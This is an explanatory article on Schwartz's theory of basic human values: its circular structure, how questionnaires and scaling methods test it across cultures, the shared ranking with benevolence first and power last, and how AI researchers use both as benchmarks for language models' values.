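# Universal value structure and universal value priorities as yardsticks for AI

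## Schwartz's values and the two claims of universality

The theory of basic human values, from social psychology, describes the broad goals that people hold important and how those goals fit together. Shalom Schwartz, a psychologist at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem, set it out in 1992, and hundreds of studies have since drawn on it. That work produced two separate claims of universality. One is that people almost everywhere organise their values by the same pattern of conflict and compatibility. The other is that most societies, on average, rank the same values highest and the same values lowest. AI researchers now use both as yardsticks for large language models by scoring a model's answers to value questions against a human reference.

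### What a value is

Schwartz and Bardi (2001), in *Value Hierarchies across Cultures*, define values as desirable goals that apply across situations, vary in importance and serve as guiding principles in people's lives. Their breadth distinguishes values from attitudes and norms. Honesty can matter at work, in sport and among strangers, while an opinion about a tax concerns only the tax. Nearly everyone approves of both safety and novelty, and people differ mainly in which they would give up for the other. Schwartz, in *A Proposal for Measuring Value Orientations across Nations*, gives the example of going to church, which may serve tradition, conformity, security and benevolence at the expense of hedonism, self-direction and stimulation. The choice therefore depends on a trade-off among values. A person's importance scores for the whole set make up a value profile, and the order of those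 scores is the person's value priorities.

Schwartz derived ten basic values from three requirements that he thinks every human society faces: the biological needs of individuals, the need to coordinate with others, and the survival and welfare of groups. Conformity, for instance, comes from the last two, because conversation and group life go well only if people restrain impulses that would hurt others. The table lists the ten values in their order round Schwartz's circle, so the last, security, is next to the first, power.

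| Value | Goal | Typical items | Wider group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Status, and control over people and resources | wealth, authority | Self-enhancement |
| Achievement | Personal success by social standards | ambitious, capable | Self-enhancement |
| Hedonism | Pleasure for oneself | enjoying life | Between self-enhancement and openness |
| Stimulation | Excitement, novelty and challenge | daring, a varied life | Openness to change |
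| Self-direction | Independent thought and action | freedom, creativity | Openness to change |
| Universalism | Tolerance and protection for all people and for nature | equality, social justice | Self-transcendence |
| Benevolence | The welfare of people one is close to | helpful, honest | Self-transcendence |
| Tradition | Respect for the customs of one's culture or religion | devout, humble | Conservation |
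| Conformity | Restraint of acts that would upset others or break norms | politeness, obedient | Conservation |
| Security | Safety and stability of society, relationships and self | social order, family security | Conservation |

In *Basic Human Values*, Schwartz distinguishes neighbouring values that can seem alike. Achievement is about showing competence in what one does, while power is about holding a dominant position. Conformity means deferring to people one deals with, such as parents and bosses, whose expectations may change. Tradition means deferring to customs and ideas fixed in the past. Benevolence is limited to the people one knows, and universalism extends beyond them.

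Schwartz concedes that nobody can definitively settle whether the list of basic values is complete. But when researchers in 18 countries added locally important values that they thought might be missing, each one correlated with the basic value to which Schwartz's team had assigned it in advance.

### The circle and its two oppositions

The order in the table predicts which motives are compatible and which conflict. An act that serves one value often serves its neighbours too and hinders values across the circle. Seeking personal success tends to strengthen one's authority over others, so achievement sits next to power. It also tends to get in the way of helping people who need one's time, so achievement sits far from benevolence. Psychologists call this pattern of compatibility and conflict the value structure.

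Two oppositions summarise the circle of values. Self-enhancement values (power and achievement) involve pursuing one's own interests, and they oppose self-transcendence values (universalism and benevolence), which involve caring for the interests of others. Openness to change values (self-direction and stimulation) favour independence and new experience, and they oppose conservation values (security, conformity and tradition), which favour order and self-restraint. Hedonism shares elements of both openness and self-enhancement. Tradition and conformity share a single wedge of the original circle, with tradition on the outside because it conflicts more strongly with the values opposite.

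Values conflict here in the sense that people cannot pursue them in a single act. According to Schwartz (2022), people can and do pursue conflicting values at different times and in different settings, so a person who rates both stimulation and security highly is unusual but not irrational. The distances between neighbouring values on the circle may also be unequal, so the value drawn directly opposite another is not necessarily the one that conflicts with it most.

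Schwartz never regarded the ten values as ten separate things. They are cuts in a continuum, much as named colours are cuts in a colour wheel, and one can cut more finely. Schwartz, Cieciuch and colleagues (2012), in *Refining the Theory of Basic Individual Values*, did so and arrived at 19. Universalism became three values (concern for all people, protection of nature, tolerance). Five others split in two:

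- self-direction into thought and action
- power into dominance and resources
- security into personal and societal
- conformity into rules and interpersonal
- benevolence into caring and dependability

Stimulation, hedonism, achievement and tradition each remained a single value. The two new values are face, the wish to protect one's public image, which falls between power and security, and humility, which falls between conservation and self-transcendence.

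Dividing the ten values into 19 is useful where a broad value mixes two motives, as security does. In Italy, Spain and Germany, people who cared about societal security were more likely to think that immigration has bad consequences, but caring about personal security did not predict this view. Researchers can also merge the 19 values into the original ten or into the four wider groups. Studies of language models use both the ten-value and 19-value versions, and rankings from the two are not directly comparable.

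### How the questionnaires work

The Schwartz Value Survey (SVS), the older of Schwartz's two main instruments, has 56 or 57 abstract items, each a word or short phrase with an explanation in brackets, such as "social justice" or "wealth". Respondents rate each item as a guiding principle in their lives, from -1 (opposed to my values) through 0 (not important) to 7 (of supreme importance). They first pick the most and least important items on a list and use those as anchors for the rest. The scale has more positive than negative points because people seldom call a value unimportant, and in pretests they drew most of their distinctions at the upper end.

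The SVS requires a lot of abstract thought, and people with little schooling found it hard. The Portrait Values Questionnaire (PVQ) measures values indirectly, without using the word "value". Respondents read short descriptions of people, such as "It is important to her to have a good time", and mark how much each person is like them. Schwartz simplified the language until 11-year-olds in Uganda, Canada and Israel understood every item. The original has 40 portraits, and the European Social Survey uses a 21-item version. The revised form, the PVQ-RR, has 57 one-sentence portraits, three for each of the 19 values, rated from 1 ("not like me at all") to 6 ("very much like me"). The score for each value is the average of its items.

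The revision made measurement more reliable. *A Repository of Schwartz Value Scales with Instructions and an Introduction* (Schwartz, 2021) reports that internal consistency for the ten values averages 0.61 in the SVS and 0.77 in the PVQ-RR. Internal consistency is how well the items meant to measure one value agree with each other, on a scale where 1 is perfect. *The Theory of Individual Values in the Chinese Population* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports that the Chinese version also measured the 19 values consistently in a sample of 9,590 people.

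All of this evidence is self-reported, and people may endorse values they do not act on. Schwartz and Bardi respond with studies from about twenty countries in which value scores correlated with behaviour as predicted, including voting, consumer purchases, delinquency and the choice of a medical specialty. Those studies are of people, so they do not establish that a language model's ratings are related to its behaviour.

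### Centring

Some people rate nearly every value as important, while others give few high ratings, so comparing raw ratings between people can mislead. Suppose two people rate three values on the PVQ scale. The first gives benevolence 6, self-direction 5 and power 4, and the second gives them 4, 3 and 2. The raw ratings suggest that the first person cares as much about power as the second does about benevolence, even though power is the first person's lowest priority and benevolence is the second's highest. Centring corrects for this by subtracting each person's average rating (5 for the first, 3 for the second) from each of their ratings. Both profiles become +1, 0 and -1, which shows that the two people have the same priorities.

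In a real study, the researcher centres the ratings by subtracting the respondent's average over the whole questionnaire from each one. Schwartz regards some such correction as critical for comparing people or groups, because trade-offs between values guide behaviour. Borg and Bardi (2016), in *Should ratings of the importance of personal values be centered?*, argue that the discarded average reflects more than a habit of giving high ratings, since someone who rates every value low may really be less guided by values than someone who rates several of them high. Centring also changes how large a correlation looks. Borg and Bardi cite a meta-analysis of 60 studies in which power correlated with agreeableness, the personality trait of being warm and cooperative, at -0.57 when the ratings were centred and only -0.25 when they were raw. Centred scores always sum to zero, so a high score on one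 value must be offset by lower scores on others.

### Structure and priorities

The two claims of universality concern different statistics of the same ratings. *Do LLMs Have Consistent Values?* (Rozen, Bezalel and colleagues, 2024) explains the distinction in terms that apply to both people and models. Priorities are first-order statistics, meaning the average score of each value across respondents and the order of those averages. Structure consists of second-order statistics, meaning the correlation between each pair of values, which shows whether respondents who rate one value high tend to rate the other high as well. Ten values yield ten averages and 45 correlations, while 19 values yield 19 averages and 171 correlations. Schwartz's circle depicts only the correlations, so it doesn't show which values people rate highest.

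Take two people, Ruth and Dan, and four of the ten values.

| | Benevolence | Universalism | Achievement | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ruth | 6 | 5 | 2 | 1 |
| Dan | 1 | 2 | 5 | 6 |

Their priorities are exactly opposite, with a rank correlation of -1, yet both profiles fit the circle. Each person gives similar ratings to the neighbouring values benevolence and universalism, and to achievement and power, but rates the two pairs very differently. Someone who rated both benevolence and power 6, and both universalism and achievement 1, would not fit the circle.

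A single profile can be consistent or inconsistent with the structure, but it can't establish the structure, because a correlation across respondents requires a group. If half of a group had Ruth's profile and half had Dan's, the group would show a perfect opposition between self-transcendence and self-enhancement, but no value would rank above another because every value would average 3.5.

The structural claim is that the values correlate in much the same way in samples from very different societies, however their members rank them. The claim about priorities is that societies' average rankings are also much the same, with benevolence first and power last. Psychologists call this shared ranking the pan-cultural hierarchy. It describes averages, so individuals like Dan can rank the values quite differently.

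Papers on AI do not always distinguish the two claims. Rozen and colleagues measure structure and priorities separately but use "value structure" for both together. *Beyond Value Benchmarks* (Zheng, Ren and colleagues, 2026) also uses the term to cover both the geometry of a model's values and their order of priority. A report that a model has a human-like value structure may therefore refer to either claim.

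### Why AI researchers took up the theory

Schwartz's values appeal to researchers partly because they provide a common vocabulary. Researchers can describe a person, a country and a chatbot with the same ten or 19 scores, and sort very different material under the same headings. Zheng and colleagues, for instance, wrote 140 moral statements and labelled each with a primary value from the 19, so that human participants and models could rank identical items.

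The other attraction is the quantity of human data. Researchers have tested the theory in nearly 100 countries, and Rozen and colleagues could take their human benchmark from an existing study of 53,472 people in 49 cultural groups. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Have Values?*, placed 106 models in the same ten-value space as about 95,000 respondents to the World Values Survey, an international poll. The circle also predicts which answers should go together, which a list of opinions does not. Yehudai, Rozen and Gera (2026) rely on this prediction in *Teaching Values to Machines*. They instruct a model to answer as a person who greatly values power, then as one who values tradition, and so on through the ten values, and compare the resulting correlations with those found in people.

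A shared vocabulary can also hide differences in what researchers measured. Chetvergov, Ukolov and colleagues (2026), in *STONIC*, note that studies often convert a model's ratings, choices and free text into Schwartz's ten values and average the results. The meaning of that average is unclear if the model rates one response highest when scoring each separately, picks another when choosing between the two, and writes about something else in free text.

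Even with clean measurements, the two claims support different conclusions about a model. If its ratings show the same correlations as people's, then when it rates power high it tends to rate benevolence low. The correlations don't show which of the two it usually favours, or whether the pattern belongs to the model or to the characters it has been told to play. If its average ratings follow the shared ranking, it puts values in the order most societies do, but any single set of its answers may still be incoherent.

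## How the shared structure is found in people

The evidence for Schwartz's circle starts as a table of ratings, with a row for each respondent and a column for each value. Researchers correlate the columns and convert the correlations into distances. A computer then places the values on a flat map so that the distances between them match the calculated distances as closely as possible. Researchers do not normally specify which values should be neighbours, so the resulting order is a test of the theory.

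### From ratings to a map

Suppose a researcher surveys several hundred people and picks four values, one from each of the wider groups. The table gives invented correlations between them.

| | Universalism | Stimulation | Power | Security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universalism | 1 | 0.36 | -0.28 | 0.36 |
| Stimulation | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 | -0.28 |
| Power | -0.28 | 0.36 | 1 | 0.36 |
| Security | 0.36 | -0.28 | 0.36 | 1 |

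People who rate universalism higher than others do also tend to rate stimulation and security higher, and power lower. A map of the values should place highly correlated values close together. *More on Multidimensional Scaling and Unfolding in R* (Mair, Groenen and de Leeuw, 2022) gives a standard formula for converting a correlation r into a distance, √(1 − r). Perfectly correlated values are 0 apart, uncorrelated values are 1 apart, and perfectly opposed values are about 1.41 apart. In the table, correlations of 0.36 become distances of 0.80, and those of -0.28 become 1.13.

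Multidimensional scaling (MDS) searches for positions that reproduce these distances. A square with sides of 0.80 works here because its diagonals are 1.13 long. Universalism is diagonally opposite power, and stimulation is diagonally opposite security. With all ten values, there are 45 distances to reproduce, and if the theory is right, the points form a ring in Schwartz's order.

Only the distances between points on the map carry information. Rotating or flipping the map doesn't change them, so maps from two countries can look quite different and still agree. Researchers therefore use a Procrustes comparison, which aligns the two maps before measuring how much they differ.

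### How well the map fits

Real correlations almost never fit a flat map exactly. The usual measure of misfit is called Stress. For every pair of values, the researcher takes the difference between the distance that the data call for and the distance on the map, and squares it. The sum of these squares, divided by the sum of the squared map distances, gives a proportion, and Stress is its square root:

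Stress = √[ Σ(d̂ − d)² / Σd² ]

Here d is the distance between two values on the map, d̂ is the distance implied by the data, and Σ is the sum over all pairs. A Stress of zero is a perfect fit. Suppose that in a second sample universalism and power are unrelated, and the other correlations are unchanged. The data now imply a distance of 1.00 between those two values, but they are 1.13 apart in the square. Keeping the square would give a Stress of about 0.06. Moving the points can reduce this, but no flat map can match all six distances.

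Value researchers often use ordinal MDS, which requires only that the distances come in the right order, with the most strongly correlated pair closest together. This is easier than also keeping the distances in proportion. For the correlations among eight items of an intelligence test, Mair and colleagues obtained a Stress of 0.227 when the proportions had to be kept and 0.015 when only the order did. By an old rule of thumb, a Stress of 0.20 is poor, 0.10 is fair and 0.05 is good, but Mair and colleagues warn against applying it mechanically, partly because Stress rises with the number of points.

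A better check is to compare the result with maps of random data. *Age and Personal Values* (Borg, Hertel and Hermann, 2017) used a Stress benchmark of 0.154 for ten points. Its maps for six age groups in a European survey had Stress values between 0.024 and 0.069 and showed essentially the same circle at every age. Doing better than random data is a weak test, though, since nearly all real data have some structure.

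Low Stress means that a flat map represents the correlations well, whatever shape the points make. Even a ring is weaker evidence than it looks, because MDS is biased towards circular arrangements, according to earlier work cited in *Testing the Circular Structure of Human Values* (Steinmetz, Isidor and Baeuerle, 2012). The order of the values is a much harder test, because the theory allows very few of the 181,440 ways to arrange ten values round a ring, not counting rotations and mirror images.

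Researchers also have some choice in which map to report. The program starts from an initial arrangement and improves it until small moves no longer help, so different starts can lead to different maps. Mair and colleagues recommend trying many starts and choosing, among the maps that fit acceptably, the one that is easiest to interpret. That is sensible for exploring data, but it makes the map a less independent test of the theory, because the theory can influence which map seems easiest to interpret.

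### The circle within individuals

A correlation between two values compares people with one another. If three people rate benevolence and power 6 and 4, 5 and 5, and 4 and 6, the two values are perfectly negatively correlated, even though the second person rates them equally and nobody rates either of them low. A circle built from correlations therefore describes a population. Daniel, Bardi and colleagues (2024) write in *Value Incoherence Precedes Value Change* that people who care more than others about one value tend to care less than others about the value that conflicts with it. Researchers need many different value profiles from a language model before they can look for a circle in its answers.

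Schwartz, however, explains the circle by what happens within a person, who finds some goals hard to pursue together. Unfolding tests this more directly by placing people and values on the same map, with each person closest to the values they rate highest. In *Personal values and their structure under universal and lexical approaches*, Borg, Dobewall and Aavik (2016) describe the underlying idea as each person searching for a compromise position among values that are partly similar and partly incompatible.

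To build the map, researchers turn each rating into a distance by subtracting it from the highest possible rating. On a six-point scale, a rating of 6 becomes a distance of 0 and a rating of 1 becomes a distance of 5. In the earlier example, Ruth's distances from benevolence, universalism, achievement and power are 0, 1, 4 and 5, and Dan's are 5, 4, 1 and 0. Both sets of distances fit perfectly on a line with benevolence at 0, universalism at 1, achievement at 4 and power at 5, if Ruth is placed at 0 and Dan at 5. Someone who rated both benevolence and power 6 would need to be at both ends of the line, so no single position would match that person's ratings. Stress measures the total misfit as before, but each pair is now a person and a value.

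Borg, Bardi and Schwartz (2017), in *Does the Value Circle Exist Within Persons or Only Across Persons?*, applied unfolding to five samples:

- 327 British psychology students, who completed the SVS
- 69 students of various subjects in Britain, who completed the 40-item PVQ
- 2,261 people representative of British residents, who completed the 21-item PVQ
- 151 adults in the United States, who completed the 40-item PVQ
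- 75 students in Iran, who completed the 40-item PVQ in Farsi

Clear circles appeared in all five samples, with the values largely in the predicted order, and the maps represented most individuals well. Unfolding tests whether one shared circle can account for everyone's ratings, and it identifies the people for whom it can't. The result is therefore good evidence that the circle is more than a by-product of averaging over people. It is weaker evidence that the circle is universal, because four of the samples were British or American and the fifth was small.

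Unfolding is also the stronger model. According to Borg and Bardi, the unfolding model implies the familiar map of correlations, but the reverse is not true. If people's ratings depend on their distances from the values, two neighbouring values get similar ratings from each person and so correlate across people. But many sets of profiles can produce the same correlations. For example, if everyone rated power one point higher, every person would move closer to power in the unfolding model, but the correlations would stay the same.

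Daniel and colleagues followed 7,126 children and adolescents in 13 samples from seven cultural groups and found that those whose first profiles fitted the circle poorly changed their values more afterwards. The link was stronger when the researchers measured each child's fit against the structure in that child's own sample rather than against the theoretical circle. Careless answering may contribute to this pattern, since random ratings fit badly and also change from one survey to the next.

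Neither kind of map directly shows what happens when a person acts. *Between‐ and within‐person structures of value traits and value states* (Skimina, Cieciuch and Revelle, 2021) came closer. Adults completed the PVQ-RR and, over a week, reported how important each value was in what they were doing. The study compared the structures of general and momentary values, each analysed both between people and within them. All four structures were stable over time and partly matched the circle. Skimina and colleagues think the within-person structure of momentary values addresses the theory most accurately, because the theory says that conflicting values are hard to serve in one action.

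### What centring does to the circle

Some people give higher ratings on average than others, which pushes up the correlations between raw ratings. Borg and Bardi analysed six samples, the five above and a survey of 54,673 people in 29 European countries. In these samples, between 76% and 100% of the correlations among the ten values were positive, including many between values that the theory places far apart.

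Centring removes almost exactly this shared component. Borg and Bardi calculated the first principal component of the ratings, the weighted combination of the ten values that captures the most variation between people. It accounted for 27% to 46% of the variation and correlated with people's plain average rating at between 0.978 and 0.995.

They then made maps from raw and from centred ratings. In one version the program could put the values anywhere, and in the other it had to put them on a perfect circle. The table gives the Stress of each map.

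| Sample | Free map, raw | Free map, centred | Perfect circle, raw | Perfect circle, centred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British psychology students | 0.078 | 0.128 | 0.195 | 0.155 |
| Students in Britain | 0.074 | 0.086 | 0.165 | 0.106 |
| British residents | 0.053 | 0.059 | 0.082 | 0.070 |
| US adults | 0.039 | 0.046 | 0.076 | 0.059 |
| Iranian students | 0.096 | 0.139 | 0.229 | 0.153 |
| 29 European countries | 0.038 | 0.039 | 0.101 | 0.045 |

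Centred ratings fit a perfect circle better in every sample. Borg and Bardi sum this up as lower Stress, but that is true only when the program has to use a perfect circle. On the free maps, centring raised Stress slightly in most samples and more noticeably in two. Centring helps by making the arrangement rounder, and the order of the values supports the theory with either kind of rating.

Unfolding the raw ratings of the 69 students in Britain gives good evidence that centring did not create the circle of values. Centring could create oppositions because centred scores sum to zero. If ten values vary equally, their correlations must average -0.11 whatever people think. A two-dimensional map of the raw ratings showed no circle. When Borg and Bardi allowed a third dimension, the ten values lay almost entirely in one flat plane, where they formed a circle very similar to the one from centred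 ratings. People's distance from the plane mainly reflected their average rating, with high raters closer to it. Centring therefore removed the extra dimension that had obscured a circle already present in the raw ratings.

A different transformation really can create an artificial circle. To turn ratings into distances for unfolding, the researcher subtracts them from the highest possible rating. If the researcher used a constant of 100 instead of 6, ratings from 1 to 6 would become distances from 99 to 94. Everyone would then be about equally far from every value, and the program could fit these distances by placing the people close together in the middle and the values in a ring around them. Borg and Bardi warn that Stress falls towards zero as the constant grows, whatever the ratings were, so a trivial map can appear to fit almost perfectly.

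### The circle in 49 cultural groups

*Measuring the Refined Theory of Individual Values in 49 Cultural Groups* (Schwartz and Cieciuch, 2022) is the largest test of the 19-value circle. It surveyed 53,472 people using 32 language versions of the PVQ-RR, and Rozen and colleagues took their human benchmark from it. Researchers in each country recruited their own participants between 2017 and 2020, mostly people who were easy to reach (convenience samples).

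The questionnaire measured most of the values reliably. For 15 of the 19, internal consistency exceeded 0.60 in at least 41 of the 49 groups. Self-direction in thought reached that level in 35 groups, achievement in 27, personal security in 16 and humility in only four. The four broader categories of values were reliable in every group. If a model puts humility in an odd place, the cause may be the questionnaire, which doesn't measure humility well in people either.

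Schwartz and Cieciuch averaged the correlations across all 49 groups, weighting each group equally, and made an MDS map from centred ratings. All 19 values appeared in the predicted order but were unevenly spaced. Societal security lay somewhat towards the centre because it correlated more strongly than the theory implies with universalism, which also involves concern for the wider society.

A Procrustes comparison then rotated each group's own map towards the average map. Agreement was measured separately for the horizontal and vertical dimensions, with a coefficient that equals 1 when two sets of positions are proportional. A group counted as matching above 0.90 and as clearly not matching below 0.85.

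The horizontal dimension separates values with a social focus (self-transcendence and conservation) from those with a personal focus (self-enhancement and openness to change). All 49 groups matched on this dimension. The vertical dimension separates growth values (self-transcendence and openness) from protection values (conservation and self-enhancement). Forty groups matched on it, and Ecuador, Ghana and the Philippines clearly did not. More developed societies tended to match more closely on the vertical dimension, where the coefficient correlated at 0.48 with the Human Development Index, a United Nations measure of health, education and income.

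This is strong evidence for a common pattern, but the perfect order is found in the average map, and a group can match that map closely and still have some neighbouring values in the wrong order. Agreement also depends on the questionnaire. For the ten broad values, Schwartz and Cieciuch report average agreement of 0.953 with the PVQ-RR, compared with only 0.525 in an earlier analysis of 53 samples of teachers who took the SVS.

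### What a universal structure can mean

The clearest exceptions involve the opposition between growth and protection. *The Value Structure in Socioeconomically Less Developed European Countries* (Strack and Dobewall, 2012) analysed 98 national samples from 33 countries in the European Social Survey. This opposition accounted for 22% of the variation in answers in Austria in 2002 but only 2% in Turkey in 2008, and it was generally weaker in less developed countries. The opposition between personal and social values did not weaken in this way. When the growth and protection opposition disappears, the circle flattens into an ellipse or even a line, and Strack and Dobewall conclude that the circle is not universal. Some of the difference may come from how people use the scale, because samples where this opposition was weak also had more respondents who gave similar ratings to everything. Steinmetz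 and colleagues found similar exceptions in a meta-analysis of 318 correlation tables covering 251,239 people. They sorted the tables into eight clusters. Three fitted the circle well, while in two the values split into only two groups, personal and social. One of these two clusters consisted mostly of Eastern European samples, but other Eastern European samples were in a cluster that came closer to the circle, so region alone does not explain the poor fit. Steinmetz and colleagues attribute the differences to combinations of culture, questionnaire and age.

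The opposition between personal and social values is close to universal in the ordinary sense. It appeared in all 49 of Schwartz and Cieciuch's groups and held even in the samples where the rest of the circle broke down. The full circle is better described as an average pattern that most societies approximate, more closely where people are better off and where researchers use the newer questionnaire. "Universal structure" is a fair name for it if the phrase allows for societies that deviate and individuals whose profiles don't fit. Since human groups don't perfectly match the human average, a language model's score means little until it is compared with the range of human groups' scores.

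## How the shared ranking is found in people

To test the claim about priorities, Schwartz and Bardi compared how different societies rank values on average, using data collected in 63 nations between 1988 and 1998. Their 2001 paper has well over a thousand citations and remains the main source for the claim.

### The average order

Schwartz and Bardi rely most on 13 representative or nearly representative samples of adults from a country, or from a place or group within one, with about 7,900 respondents in total. They then looked for the same ranking among roughly 14,000 school teachers in 56 nations and 19,000 college students in 54. Teachers and students have more schooling than the general public, but each group is fairly similar from country to country, which makes countries easier to compare.

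All respondents completed the Schwartz Value Survey. Schwartz and Bardi weighted every nation equally, whatever its sample size, and centred each sample's ratings on 4.00. The table gives the average importance of each value.

| Value | 13 national samples | Teachers | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | 4.72 | 4.68 | 4.59 |
| Self-direction | 4.42 | 4.45 | 4.58 |
| Universalism | 4.42 | 4.41 | 4.25 |
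| Security | 4.38 | 4.25 | 3.99 |
| Conformity | 4.19 | 4.17 | 3.98 |
| Achievement | 3.85 | 3.85 | 4.02 |
| Hedonism | 3.73 | 3.41 | 3.82 |
| Stimulation | 3.08 | 2.92 | 3.43 |
| Tradition | 2.85 | 3.02 | 2.73 |
| Power | 2.35 | 2.38 | 2.39 |

Benevolence comes first and power last in all three columns, but several places in between are close to ties. In the national samples, self-direction and universalism share second place, and security does not differ significantly from either. Among students, benevolence leads self-direction by only 0.01. The gaps are wider at the bottom. In the national samples, power is half a point below tradition, which is about the same as the gap between the first and fifth values.

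The order in the national samples has a rank correlation of 0.98 with the order among teachers and 0.96 with the order among students. Schwartz and Bardi also recalculated the teacher and student averages with equal weight for eight regions of the world, in case some regions had contributed too many nations, and found that neither order changed.

The 13 national samples are less representative than their name suggests. They include factory workers in Shanghai, adults in Osaka, employed men in the Netherlands and employed white people in one South African town. None of them is a black African sample, so the set given the most weight leaves out the populations that fit the ranking worst.

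### How closely societies agree

Averaging always produces some ranking, even if no single society follows it. Schwartz and Bardi therefore correlated each sample's ten scores with the average of the other samples in its set, so that a sample's own scores could not raise its correlation. The mean correlation was 0.92 for the national samples, 0.90 for teachers and 0.91 for students. Among the 13 national samples, Chile had the lowest correlation (0.80) and white South Africans the highest (0.97). Across all three sets, 83% of samples had a correlation of at least 0.80.

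These figures are Pearson correlations, which depend on the distances between scores as well as on their order. Power, tradition and stimulation score so far below the other values that a society that also scores these three low can get a high correlation, almost regardless of how it orders the top values. A society with the same scores as the 13 national samples, but with the top five reversed so that conformity came first and benevolence fifth, would still have a Pearson correlation of 0.95 with the original scores. Its rank correlation would be 0.78.

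Teachers in Namibia, like those in the other black African samples, rated conformity above every other value, yet their scores correlated at 0.90 with the worldwide average. Schwartz and Bardi also report high rank correlations, with medians of 0.91 for the national samples, 0.88 for teachers and a noticeably lower 0.82 for students.

### The African, Fijian and Philippine exceptions

Agreement varied little from region to region, except in Africa. Correlations averaged 0.80 for African teachers and 0.73 for African students. The student average would be lower without the white South Africans, who reached 0.84. Ugandan students had the lowest correlation of any sample, 0.57.

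African samples, however, agreed closely with one another. Their average correlation with the rest of their region was 0.92 for teachers and 0.94 for students. In the other regions large enough to check, nations were barely closer to their neighbours than to the world average. A few African samples did not clearly distinguish all ten values, so careless or confused answers may explain some of the results, but confusion alone would not make samples from different countries agree this well. Every black African sample put conformity first and gave self-direction unusually little importance. Students in Fiji and the Philippines did the same, and their correlations with the worldwide average were 0.62 and 0.69. Filipino teachers were much closer to it, at 0.86.

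Schwartz and Bardi suggest that large households explain the African pattern. In the African nations they studied, the average household had more than ten people, often from several generations and with children of different mothers. That many people can live closely together only if they follow rules and restrain their impulses, which makes conformity vital. People may identify less with each member of the household, so benevolence does less to hold it together. Self-direction is disruptive in such a setting, and children have little privacy in which they might develop a sense of independence. Schwartz and Bardi add that daily life in these societies had long been fairly stable, so they had less need for people who think up new ways of doing things.

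They did not test this explanation statistically. They point out that these nations had larger households and higher birth rates than all the others they studied. They reject industrialisation as the key factor because some samples from industrialised countries, such as French and Swiss teachers, also fit the ranking rather poorly.

*Causes of Culture* (Schwartz, 2009) provides some indirect support. Schwartz measured embeddedness, a country's emphasis on group loyalty, obedience and the traditional order, in 77 cultural groups. Embeddedness correlated above 0.50 with both household size and family size, and both correlations remained significant after he controlled for national wealth. But embeddedness is broader than conformity, and Schwartz left household and family size out of his causal analysis because he thinks that values also influence family size. Three other factors (the historically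 dominant religion, ethnic diversity and how long a country had had a working state) accounted for 65% of the variation in embeddedness. Household size is therefore associated with the African pattern, but its causal role is unproven. Neither study ran the more direct test of comparing people from large and small households within one country.

### Why benevolence ranks first and power last

Schwartz and Bardi explain the usual order by what groups need from their members. The most important need is cooperation in close groups such as families, because constant conflict there would threaten the group's survival. The second is productive work, including solving problems and finding new methods. The third is for members to satisfy some of their own desires, since people who get nothing for themselves stop contributing. Parents, teachers and leaders encourage values that meet these needs and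 discourage values that get in the way. The table shows how each value helps or hinders these needs, in roughly the order of the ranking.

| Value | Cooperation in close groups | Productive work | Gratification of the self |
|---|---|---|---|
| Benevolence | Essential | | |
| Self-direction | Rarely a threat | Strong help | Help |
| Universalism | Help, mainly with outsiders | | |
| Security, conformity | Help | Possible hindrance | Possible hindrance |
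| Achievement | Possible hindrance | Help | Help |
| Hedonism, stimulation | Little effect | Little effect | Help |
| Tradition | Some help | | |
| Power | Frequent hindrance | Some help | Help |

Benevolence comes first because it serves the most important need directly. Children learn it early, at home, and people who have internalized it will help others even when nobody is watching. Self-direction ranks high because people who like to explore and decide for themselves put effort into their work, find better ways to do it, and enjoy it, usually without taking anything from anyone else. It therefore serves the second and third needs without harming the first. Power satisfies some people's own desires, and societies must tolerate some of it to reward effort and justify their hierarchies. But pursuing power often means dominating or exploiting others, which damages cooperation.

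Schwartz and Bardi call this account tentative and say that no evidence yet settles the matter. They developed it after seeing the ranking, so its fit to the ranking does not test it. The account is also flexible. Tradition contributes to group solidarity, which might have put it near the top, but Schwartz and Bardi argue that it concerns abstract beliefs and symbols more than the everyday behaviour that others want to control. They also use the need for cooperation to explain both why benevolence comes first in most societies and why conformity comes first in the African samples, attributing the difference to household size. Because the account concerns groups of people who raise children and depend on one another, applying it to AI would take a separate argument.

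An alternative explanation comes from self-determination theory, which holds that people have inborn psychological needs for close relationships, autonomy and personal growth. On this view, benevolence and self-direction express these needs and are satisfying in themselves, while money, fame and power are not, so the ranking would reflect what satisfies individuals more than what holds groups together. *Cross-cultural evidence of value structures and priorities in childhood* reports that the adult ranking had already taken form among 3,088 children aged 7 to 11 in six countries, who completed a picture-based survey. This finding is equally consistent with early teaching in the family and with inborn needs.

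### Item choice and flattering answers

A value's average depends on the items that measure it. If the SVS described benevolence attractively and power unattractively, the ranking would partly reflect its wording. Schwartz and Bardi reply that they chose items to cover the meaning of each value, without regard to how important people find them. They add that the order held across 39 language versions with different terms.

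They also randomly split the items for each value into two half-length questionnaires and compared the two resulting rankings, using average ratings from 49 samples. Over 20 splits, the scores from the two halves correlated at 0.82 on average (range 0.70 to 0.88), after correcting for the shorter length. Most values moved by no more than a place or two. This is good evidence for the broad order, but 0.82 is lower than the typical correlation between one country and the rest. That comparison is rough, because an average over many countries is steadier than half a questionnaire, but it suggests that the choice of items can matter about as much as the choice of country, and that small differences in rank deserve little weight.

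Respondents may also rate benevolence highly because it makes them look good. *Value priorities and social desirability* (Schwartz, Verkasalo and colleagues, 1997) examined this in 207 Israeli adults and 131 Finnish social work students, who rated their values and completed the Marlowe-Crowne scale, which identifies people who claim implausibly good conduct. Both samples supported the prediction that high scorers would care more about values that promote social harmony (conformity, security, benevolence and tradition) and less about self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement and power. This pattern differs from the shared ranking, which places self-direction near the top and tradition near the bottom. A wish to look good therefore cannot easily explain the whole order, though it could contribute to the positions of benevolence and power.

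Because this method relies on correlations, it would miss a bias that everyone shares. *On being better than average in values* reports data that make such a bias plausible. Participants ranked benevolence first, self-direction second and power last. Those in the top third for benevolence rated themselves well above others on it, but even those in the top third for power did not rate themselves above others on power. People either understate their own interest in power or overestimate everyone else's.

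Schwartz and Bardi accept that the values at the top are socially desirable, and they seek to explain why societies come to regard some values as more desirable than others. They deny that the order results from individuals trying to make a good impression when they answer the questionnaire.

### The ranking as a baseline

Most societies share much of the order, so a group's ranking alone is of little use for identifying what is distinctive in its culture. Schwartz and Bardi recommend comparing the group with the worldwide average, much as psychologists compare a person's personality score with other people's scores. They illustrate this with 149 teachers in Singapore and about 1,700 students at five American universities. The table shows each group's ranking and how far its scores lie above or below the norm for teachers or students, measured in standard deviations of the national averages.

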